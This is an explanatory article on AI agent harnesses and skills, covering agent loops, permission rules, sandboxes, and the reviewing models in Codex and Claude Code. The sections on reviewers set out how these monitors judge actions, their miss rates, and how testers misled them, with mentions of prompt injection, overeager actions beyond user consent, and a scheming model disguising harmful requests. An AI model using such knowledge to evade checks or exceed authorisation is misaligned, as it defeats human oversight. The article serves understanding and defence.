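# Agent harnesses and skills: how the software and instructions around an AI model shape what it does

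## What agent harnesses and skills are

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs, editing files and searching the web, over many steps. This software, called the agent harness, calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, chooses what text it sees and limits what it may do. A skill is a reusable folder of instructions for one class of tasks, such as reviewing code changes or preparing spreadsheets, which the harness offers to the model when it is relevant. Changing the harness or the skills can change what an agent does even when the model stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from programming. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) say that differences between harnesses are best documented in programming, and they treat the extension to other work as a hypothesis.

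A language model on its own takes text in and gives text back. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that the bare model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. In *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), Vivek Trivedy of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lists what such a model can't do unaided, including running code, looking up current information and keeping track of anything from one exchange to the next. Even an ordinary chatbot needs a small wrapper, a loop that stores the earlier messages and adds each new one to the end.

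### One task, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for developers building on its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a small job from start to finish. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file contains program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives on this call: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), descriptions of the available tools, any earlier conversation, and the request itself. All of this has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can process at once.

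The model replies with a tool call. A tool is an action the harness can perform, such as reading a file or running a command, and a tool call is structured text that names the tool and supplies the details. This call names Bash, the tool that runs terminal commands, and includes the command that starts the tests. The harness runs the command only after checking the call against its rules and, if they require it, getting the user's approval. The output shows three test failures, and the harness adds it to the context and calls the model again.

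On the second turn the model asks to read two files, the code and its tests. On the third it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth it reports the fix in one sentence, without a tool call, and the loop ends. If the harness had refused one of these actions, the model would have received the refusal as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

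The run stops because the fourth response contains no tool call, not directly because the tests pass. If the model had announced success after the first turn, this basic loop would have stopped there too. Developers therefore add other stop conditions. The crudest is a cap on turns, and in this example a cap of two would have ended the run before the edit. With a spending cap, the last response can push the total over the limit, because Claude Code checks the cost only after a response arrives.

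A harness can also make it harder for the model to stop. Trivedy describes hooks, which are pieces of code that the harness runs at fixed moments. A hook can run a test suite when the model tries to finish and send any errors back to the model. In the "Ralph loop", a hook intercepts the attempt to finish and gives the model the original request again in a fresh context, with the progress so far saved in files.

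### The seven parts

Trivedy's formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", is a good summary, but it doesn't show what a harness contains. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several open-source projects. They found seven parts that the designers of every harness have to make a decision about, even if they decide to leave a part out. The smallest harness was Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project from Princeton and Stanford.

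| Part | What it does | In Mini-SWE-Agent | In a larger harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions; handles stopping and recovery from errors | A plain loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with some actions in parallel |
| Model connection | Builds the prompt and exchanges messages with the model's provider | One library call and one template | Pi: support for 35 providers |
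| Tools | Define and carry out the actions open to the agent | Bash only | Claude Code: 43 tools |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window; keeps knowledge between sessions | A message list that grows without limit | Codex: a memory that the agent maintains across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Settles which actions run, which need approval and which the harness forbids | Limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and operating-system isolation |
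| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates subagents, which are further agents for parts of a task | None | Claude Code: subagents that can start subagents |
| Extensions | Let users add settings, hooks, skills and outside tools | Python components that a developer can swap | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

Mini-SWE-Agent shows how little an agent needs. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes an early version that queries the model, runs the Bash command in its reply, shows it the result, and repeats until the task is complete. The program doesn't need the structured tool calls that model providers offer, because it searches the text of the reply for a command. The well-known figure of 100 lines refers to this core. According to the project's page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, the environment, model connection and run script add a bit more code. Barbaste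 and colleagues put the whole codebase at around 5,000 lines, compared with about 1.1 million for Codex.

The developers of Mini-SWE-Agent report that it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that human annotators checked. Barbaste and colleagues say this is in the same range as the scores reported for far larger systems, but warn that the developers measured these scores themselves, with different models and at different dates. The comparison therefore can't show how much a harness contributes to success, though it does show that a working agent can be tiny. Barbaste and colleagues think the other million lines of code in a larger system are largely for things this kind of benchmark doesn't measure: safety, recovery from failures, cost control and user interfaces. In OpenCode, another of the eleven, about three-fifths of the code, excluding tests,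 belongs to the apps through which people use the agent.

Gertler and colleagues count eight parts rather than seven. Unlike Barbaste and colleagues, they separate the sandbox (technical limits on the files, network and processes that an agent can reach) from the permission rules, which set what it may do within those limits. They do this because an agent confined to its project folder may still delete everything in the folder, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already broken out of its sandbox. A description that reports one "security layer" doesn't show which of these failures a system is vulnerable to.

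The model and harness are also less separate than the formula implies. Trivedy notes that companies train the models behind products such as Claude Code and Codex using the harness, so the models become adapted to particular tools. Changing how the file-editing tool works can lower performance, even though a person would barely notice the difference.

### Harness, scaffold, framework

People in the field do not agree on what to call these things. Hugging Face distinguishes the scaffold from the harness. The scaffold is what the model works from: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the format of its replies, and what it retains from step to step. The harness is the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the loop. In the example above, the description of Bash would be part of the scaffold, and the code that ran the tests would be part of the harness.

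When Barbaste and colleagues distinguish the terms at all, they do so differently, using "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it. Anthropic treats the two as synonyms. Gertler and colleagues mention another usage, in which the scaffold is whatever developers assemble before the model runs. They reject it because the harness keeps rebuilding that material during the run by adding tool results, reloading instructions and dropping old messages.

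That last objection seems to count against narrow distinctions generally, including Hugging Face's split, because the running code manages context. Hugging Face says the split matters most when engineers need to reason about the layers separately, as in training a model, and it acknowledges the broad use of "harness" in products such as Claude Code and Codex. In that broad sense, now the common one, "harness" covers all the software around the model, including prompts.

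An agent harness, which lets a model act, is different from an evaluation harness, which tests the whole agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that runs tests from end to end: it hands out the tasks, records each step, grades the results and adds up the scores. Every published score for an agent therefore reflects both the model and its agent harness. To compare models, the SWE-bench team gives each one the same very simple agent harness, Mini-SWE-Agent.

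A framework is a library that a developer imports to build an agent. LangChain and its sister product LangGraph are the usual examples. Arize's *What is an agent harness?*, an opinion piece from a company with its own agent products, objects strongly to calling LangGraph a harness and partly blames that usage on a slogan from Trivedy's post, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Arize has a point, because the slogan, taken literally, would count the files an agent is editing as part of the harness, and Gertler and colleagues expressly exclude those. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied imports a general-purpose framework to run its agent. But LangChain has since built a harness, Deep Agents, on top of LangGraph, so the distinction between frameworks and harnesses is weakening.

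### Where the term came from

The term "agent harness" was in use by 29 September 2025, when Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* referred to "the agent harness that powers Claude Code". Anthropic published *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* on 26 November 2025 and formally defined "agent harness (or scaffold)" in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* on 9 January 2026. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) therefore incorrectly credits the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto with introducing the term in February 2026.

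Hashimoto's *My AI Adoption Journey*, published on 5 February 2026, describes his practice of engineering a fix whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that the agent never makes that mistake again. He wrote that he had "grown to calling this 'harness engineering'" and would happily switch to another term if one existed. Conffab's *Harness Engineering* (2026) shows that within two weeks people were discussing an OpenAI article under the same name.

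Credit for the second phrase, "harness engineering", is also disputed. The engineer Addy Osmani says in *Agent Harness Engineering* that Trivedy coined it. Barbaste and colleagues say, more plausibly, that Hashimoto used the phrase in passing and Trivedy then defined and developed it. So Hashimoto helped to popularise "harness engineering", and "agent harness" is at least four months older than his post.

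### Skills

A skill packages the know-how for a kind of task. According to Hugging Face, a tool is a single action ("run this command"), whereas a skill bundles what an agent needs to reach a goal, such as investigating a bug, forming a hypothesis and writing a fix. A prompt can contain the same advice, but somebody has to type it each time or leave it permanently in the context. A skill is stored in a folder. The harness shows the model a short description and loads the full instructions only when the model needs them, which is known as progressive disclosure. Developers can also teach a model a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples and changing its weights. Using a skill doesn't change the weights. Anyone who can edit a text file can correct a skill, and the correction takes effect the next time an agent loads the file.

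Loading skills only when they are needed matters because context is limited. Trivedy points to "context rot", the tendency of models to get worse at a task as their context window fills up, and presents skills as a remedy for harnesses that load too many tool descriptions before work begins. Skills have spread quickly. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills in the SKILL.md format, named after the main text file in each skill. Eight support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the older standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

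### Guidance and enforcement

Everything in a harness steers the agent through either text or code. System prompts, skills and project instruction files (usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) are text that the model reads, and they work if the model follows them. Permission rules, sandboxes, hooks and spending caps are code that takes effect regardless of what the model produces. Gertler and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe written procedures as context that the model can see, and say that a check that must happen every time needs a control outside the model's discretion.

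Suppose a team wants its agent never to delete whole folders. It can write that rule in CLAUDE.md, and a good model will probably follow it. Or it can install a hook that makes the harness run a short script before each command. In an example from Anthropic's reference manual, the script checks for "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. If the script finds that text, it returns a denial, and Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason. The script still allows a command that deletes one ordinary file.

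Guidance can also be lost in long sessions. When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step, and advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the harness sends again with every request. Those rules are still only text, so the model may not follow them. A hook runs outside the context window, so compaction can't remove it.

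Guidance can still work well in place of code. Hashimoto keeps an AGENTS.md file for Ghostty, his terminal program, in which each line addresses a bad behaviour he had seen, and he reports that the file "almost completely resolved them all". This is one developer's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible for the problems he describes, such as agents running the wrong commands or looking for the wrong functions. Code that blocks a wrong command doesn't by itself show the agent the right one. Code also enforces only what its author wrote, so a script that looks for "rm -rf" will let through a Python program that deletes the same folder.

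Skills can mix guidance and enforcement, since many include scripts as well as instructions. A scripted safety check inside a skill is still guidance if the model chooses whether to run it, even though the script does the same thing each time it runs. The check becomes an enforced limit only when the harness runs it.

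## How Codex and Claude Code decide which actions may run

The command `git push` is a good test of how a harness controls an agent. Git is the program most developers use to record versions of their code, and `git push` sends newly recorded versions from the developer's computer to a shared copy on a server. Developers do this many times a day, usually without harm, but a push can also publish a password, overwrite a colleague's work or trigger the release of a broken website. A harness that allowed every push would eventually let a harmful one through, but blocking them all would make it useless for much of programming.

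In a July 2026 study of the source code, Barbaste and colleagues describe four layers of control in Codex and three in Claude Code. They based their account of Claude Code on an unofficial copy of the code that circulated in March 2026, and they say this part of their study is the hardest for others to reproduce. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation confirms the outline and updates several details.

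### A push in Codex

Codex's four layers are written rules, hooks, a model that reviews requests, and an operating-system sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues list the sandbox last, but it comes into play first, because its limits are why most requests need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings let the agent read files, edit the project folder and run commands there without asking, but block network access. A push needs the network, so the agent must ask to run it outside the sandbox.

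Codex then compares the command with any written rules. In the format that OpenAI's *Rules* documents, a rule for pushes could look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status", "git -C ../site push"],
)
```

The rule matches commands that begin with the words in the pattern. The decision can be "allow", "prompt" (ask for approval each time) or "forbidden", and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. The last two lines are tests. When Codex loads the file, it checks that the rule matches the "match" example and none of the "not_match" examples. If "push" were misspelled in the pattern, the "match" example would fail, and the author would find the mistake before relying on the rule.

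The rule doesn't match the final example, `git -C ../site push`, because the command doesn't begin with `git push`, even though it is a real push from a neighbouring folder. Codex splits `git add . && git push` into two commands and checks each one. If a script contains anything more complicated, such as a variable, Codex compares the rules with the whole script as a single command. An "allow" rule for `git push` then no longer applies, which is the cautious result, but neither does a "forbidden" rule. The sandbox covers this gap, because the push still can't reach the network without approval.

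A command that matches an "allow" rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` therefore lets the agent run any Python program outside the sandbox, including one that pushes code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this rule. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. Users can end up with such rules without writing them, because Codex may propose a rule when it asks for approval. OpenAI tells users to check these proposals carefully.

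Hooks can make finer distinctions because they are programs. A team could write a hook that checks the target branch (a separate line of versions) and blocks pushes to `main`, which usually holds the official version. Like any hook, it would cover only the cases its author thought of.

If no rule or hook decides whether the push may run, it needs approval. By default, Codex asks the user, who can choose to send such requests to a reviewing model instead. Barbaste and colleagues found this reviewer in the source code under the name Guardian. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a separate Codex agent that only judges whether the proposed action should run. It receives a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.

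The reviewer follows a written policy that allows low-risk and medium-risk actions, blocks critical-risk actions, and requires enough authorisation from the user for high-risk actions. If the user asked for a push to the team's own server, it would probably pass. Pushing private code to an unknown server would count as leaking data, one of the main harms the policy covers.

Codex doesn't run the push if the reviewer crashes, times out or returns a malformed answer. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the push is dangerous. If the reviewer refuses the push, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result through a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

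An approved push runs outside the sandbox, so approval is the last protection against a bad one. For programs that run inside it, the sandbox is the most reliable of the four layers, because the operating system enforces it on every program the agent starts. A Python program that gets past a hook looking for "rm -rf" still can't delete a folder outside the project. The sandbox generally doesn't prevent deletion inside the project, but Codex makes the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, and the `.codex` folder, which holds the project's Codex settings, read-only.

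The sandbox limits writing more than reading. On Linux, according to Barbaste and colleagues, it makes the whole disk readable but only chosen folders writable. A command can therefore read private files elsewhere on the computer, but the closed network stops it from sending them out. OpenAI warns that commands get unrestricted outbound access if a user opens the network without turning on Codex's network filter. Agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real systems in 2026, so a sandbox's protection depends on how it is configured.

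### The same push in Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code have nearly opposite defaults. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox and asks a person about exceptions, unless the user turns on the reviewing model. Claude Code leaves the sandbox off unless the user turns it on, but on most plans a second model now checks the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 14 August as the date from which new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, which remained optional for Enterprise customers and API users at that point.

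Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the sandbox is optional because sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of work. Users have to configure each new capability, and any action that needs the network breaks the isolation. A push needs the network, as Codex's handling of it shows.

In the March source code, Barbaste and colleagues found that an action passed first through rules and hooks, then a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous), and finally a dialog with the user. Auto mode keeps the rules and the classifier but shows the user far fewer dialogs. File searches, file reads, and edits within the project skip the classifier. A narrow rule that always allows `git push` would let the push skip it too. Claude Code suspends much broader rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, while auto mode is on. Anthropic says its list of overly broad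 rules will inevitably be incomplete.

Without such a rule, the push goes to the classifier. The default policy lists more than twenty reasons to block an action, including pushing directly to `main` and "force-pushing", which overwrites the shared history. An exception allows pushes to the branch the agent is using in that session. The classifier also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that may be routine on the team's private server may leak code if it goes to a public one.

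The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the push, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request, and that a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic calls such rules "hard denies", but they are less reliable than cutting off network access, because a model still has to recognise that a given command falls under one of them.

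The two reviewing models also receive different information. OpenAI's gets the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic removes both, so its classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic says it does this because an agent might argue persuasively that a dangerous push is safe, and because tool results might contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or webpage to take control of the agent.

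Because of this protection, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can look at the list, but the list may contain planted text. Anthropic says that adding the agent's messages and tool results made its classifier worse at catching overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user authorised. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same model, so it is unclear which is better.

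Anthropic uses a separate detector for planted text. It scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to the context if something looks like an injection. The scan runs regardless of what the agent does, but the agent may ignore the warning because it is only text. The classifier must still approve any action the agent then tries.

Subagents need an extra check because the main agent's instructions look to them like messages from the user, so a task that no person requested would seem authorised. The classifier reviews the task when the main agent hands it over and can refuse it. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back, but it can then only attach a warning.

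### Approval fatigue

People who are asked to approve every risky action stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue, which weakens the case for asking a person rather than a model. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97%. A high approval rate alone is little evidence of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, so people evidently do object when asked about something they care about.

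An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers got worse over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is only part of the explanation, since even near the beginning about five in six testers approved a command they should have refused. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer looking after a company's database.

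Too many permission requests also lead people to remove the protection. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same pattern at OpenAI, where users annoyed by interruptions switched to full access or wrote overly broad rules.

A reviewing model greatly reduces interruptions to the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

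### How often the reviewing models are wrong

A reviewer can mistakenly block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for each kind of mistake, nearly all from tests they ran or paid for.

| Reviewing model | What it judged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
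| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code's classifier | The dangerous commands from the tester experiment | Missed 11% |
| Codex's reviewer | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
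| Codex's reviewer | Artificial prompt injections that ran hostile code, stole secrets or uploaded data | Missed 0.7% |

These figures can't show which reviewer is better, because the companies used different test cases. OpenAI's 0.7% also depends on which attacks count. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data, the reviewer missed 9.8%. They say most of the additional attacks it missed weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer about them.

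The 17% is the most worrying figure because it comes from actions agents really tried to take. It is imprecise, since it is based on only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic says it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

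The second stage of the classifier accounts for some of these misses. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth of that level, and Anthropic chose to accept a higher miss rate in return. That choice is defensible for a product, since users who get constant false alarms may switch the checks off.

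Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then changed the classifier. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never received, fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, against Claude Code and Codex. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so auto mode had little left to prevent. OpenAI's controls made a much bigger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.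 The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

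Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Such a model could word a harmful request so that it looked harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The tester experiment gives reason to doubt how well they will do it, but reviewing one important change is much easier than reviewing the hundredth request of the afternoon.

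### Hermes, OpenCode and Pi

Other harnesses use less confinement. Neither Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, nor OpenCode includes its own operating-system sandbox, though both are among the largest harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied.

Hermes can run the agent in an outside container instead. When the agent works directly on the user's computer, Hermes undoes common tricks for disguising commands, then checks the commands against 47 dangerous patterns. Users can turn approvals off with a setting that Hermes, like several other harnesses, calls "yolo". Even then, Hermes blocks twelve kinds of command, including wiping the whole disk and shutting down the machine. It reads the setting only at startup, so that a malicious skill can't change it during a session.

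Persuasive text can't change what a fixed list like this blocks, and checking a command against it takes almost no computation. But the examples Barbaste and colleagues give are all commands that wreck a computer. A short list of forbidden commands is unlikely to stop a push that publishes a customer database, because that push is an ordinary Git command.

OpenCode allows nearly everything within the project by default, so an ordinary `git push` would run without asking. It does ask before the agent touches files outside the project, reads `.env` files (which often hold passwords) or keeps repeating the same call. Users can write stricter rules, and these are precise because OpenCode analyses the structure of each command. For example, choosing "always allow" for one commit covers other commits but not every Git command.

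Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, runs its built-in tools with all the user's permissions and without asking for approval. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users who want isolation can add it through extensions, such as one that runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Pi's one built-in check is that it loads a project's extensions and skills only from locations the user trusts.

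Pi's developers have a point, because someone who believes that a command filter is a secure boundary may give the agent access to things it should never reach. The argument is weaker against a sandbox like Codex's, which the operating system enforces and whose limits OpenAI documents. Their approach also leaves users to protect themselves, and many Claude Code users did not bother to keep the protection they already had.

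### Rules that left the prompt

Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and concluded that companies are moving rules about behaviour from the prompt into configuration that the harness enforces. They say this is happening because models have absorbed the rules and harnesses have gained better means of control.

Barbaste and colleagues' main example is committing, or recording a new version in Git. In April, every system prompt in the study that mentioned Git told the agent not to commit unless the user asked. By July, Mistral had deleted the rule "Never Commit" from its harness, Vibe, and OpenAI's newest Codex prompts had dropped their version too. The researchers say that Codex replaced such rules with feature flags, settings that switch a behaviour on or off.

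Details elsewhere in the study don't support this. The Codex flag affected only how commits credited their author, not whether the agent could commit, and OpenAI had retired it by July. Mistral replaced its ban with other prompt text that tells the agent how to commit and sign the result. So OpenAI removed the rule and Mistral reversed it, but neither moved the ban into code. Claude Code, OpenCode and Hermes still have the ban in their prompts.

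The claim that models have absorbed the rule is also untested. Barbaste and colleagues read source code and didn't run the agents, so they can't show that the new models refrain from committing when nobody tells them to. An equally good explanation is that the companies now trust their agents more and no longer mind if they commit. The researchers suggest this when they describe the old agreement on committing as "a snapshot of trust calibration". That trust has limits, since none of the prompts allows the agent to push on its own initiative.

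There is better evidence that enforcement has grown. Git records a commit by writing to the `.git` folder, which Codex's sandbox makes read-only by default, so a commit needs approval whatever the prompt contains. Administrators can also impose settings that users can't override. *Running Codex safely* shows OpenAI's own configuration, which allows only the two confined sandbox modes and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar internet domain.

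Moving a rule into code matters because a prompt can describe a control that doesn't exist. According to the description of OpenCode's editing tool that the model receives, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for this check in the tool's code and found none. A model that believes the description will read the file first, but it could edit the file without doing so.

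The new reviewing models follow policies written in prose, so policy has not moved entirely out of prose. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy as a text file that companies can adapt, and Anthropic lets users add descriptions of trusted services and forbidden actions to the classifier's prompt. If a company writes there that agents must never push customer data to a public server, the agent can't overrule the resulting refusal. But the refusal depends on a second model correctly inferring from a few lines of text that the push contains customer data.

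## How OpenAI and Anthropic keep agents on course over long projects

Permission checks cover one action at a time, so an agent can pass all of them for days and still ruin a project, for example by forgetting an early decision or declaring the work finished when half of it is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they deal with this. The accounts come from the people who built the systems and have no independent controls, so they are good evidence of what the engineers did but much weaker evidence of how well each part works.

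### A product written by Codex

*Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (2026), by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI, describes a software project whose team decided that no person would write any of the code. The team started with an empty repository (the folder that holds a software project and its history) in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines, all written by Codex, including the tests, the documentation and the tools for managing the repository. The engineers directing the agents, three at first and later seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and outsiders were testing an early version.

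Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but this can't be checked because nobody built the same product by hand. The line count is also a poor measure of achievement, since an agent can easily write more code than a product needs. OpenAI staff use the product daily, which is better evidence that it works, though the article gives no figures on bugs.

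Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on the agents' environment rather than on Codex. The engineers had ruled out writing code themselves, so whenever Codex failed, they asked what it lacked and had Codex build it. For example, Codex had no way to see whether its changes worked, so the team let it start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate that copy through a browser and search its logs. Codex could then act on requests such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the result. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours.

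The team first put its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up context that Codex needed for the task, and important rules got lost among the others. Rules also went out of date, and one long file was hard to check automatically for errors.

The replacement is about 100 lines long and works as a table of contents for a folder of documents on subjects such as the product's design, planned features and security. An agent working on the sign-up process, for instance, can open the file on new-user onboarding without reading the rest. This is the same progressive disclosure that skills use. For complicated jobs, the team also stores a written plan alongside the code, with a log of progress and decisions.

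Codex can use only what it can find, so if the engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, the agents can't use the decision until someone adds it to the repository. Automated checks make sure the documents follow the agreed structure and link to each other properly. A scheduled agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

### From a mistake to a rule

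Lopopolo says guidance in documents wasn't enough to keep the code consistent, so the team turned some of its rules into linters, which are programs that check code for forbidden patterns. One rule divides each area of the product into six layers, from basic data definitions to the screens that users see, and lets code depend on other layers in one direction only. If Codex breaks this rule, the linter reports an error.

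The error message also includes instructions for fixing the problem. These are only guidance, but Codex sees them right after making the mistake, when they are most useful, rather than hours earlier among a hundred other instructions.

When a reviewer's comment or a user's bug report reveals a mistake, the team adds a rule to the documents or builds it into a tool. If the documents don't prevent the mistake, the team adds a check for it.

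This is close to Hashimoto's practice of engineering a fix after every agent error, which he had described six days earlier. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, an article on programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes that OpenAI's text uses the word "harness" only once and suggests that Hashimoto's post may have inspired OpenAI's title. Some of Hashimoto's fixes are lines in AGENTS.md, and others are tools, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs a chosen set of tests. He found that an agent usually corrects its own mistakes if it has a way to check its work.

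Rules like these cover only the mistakes somebody has noticed. Codex also copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so a poor solution can spread. The OpenAI team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote its preferences as general principles and set background agents to look for violations and propose small repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

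Few checks can hold up a change for long, and human review is optional. If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible in a project with less output, but argues that when agents work so fast, correcting mistakes takes little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. That is reasonable for an untidy function or a broken button in an internal product, but not for a mistake such as leaking customer data, which no later correction can undo.

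Lopopolo says the agents' ability to carry a feature from start to finish depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and he doesn't claim the method will work everywhere. He also says nobody on the team knows how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

### Anthropic's progress files

Anthropic approached long projects as a problem of handing work from one session to the next. Its November 2025 post, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, compares this to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

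Anthropic asked Claude to build a copy of claude.ai, its chat website, and saw two main kinds of failure. Sometimes Claude tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, Claude had to guess what had happened and spend a lot of time getting the basic program to work again. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the website existed, and declare the job done.

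Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from all the others. Instead of asking Claude to start on the website, this prompt asks it to prepare four things:

- a script called `init.sh`, which sets up the development environment
- a file called `claude-progress.txt`, in which each session logs what it has done
- a first Git commit, which records the starting files
- a list of every feature that the finished website needs.

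The list for the copy of claude.ai had more than 200 entries. One entry covers the "New Chat" button, which should create a fresh conversation, and lists five steps for testing it, from opening the main page to checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. Each entry ends with a field called "passes", which the first session sets to "false". An agent inclined to declare the website finished can see at once how many features still fail.

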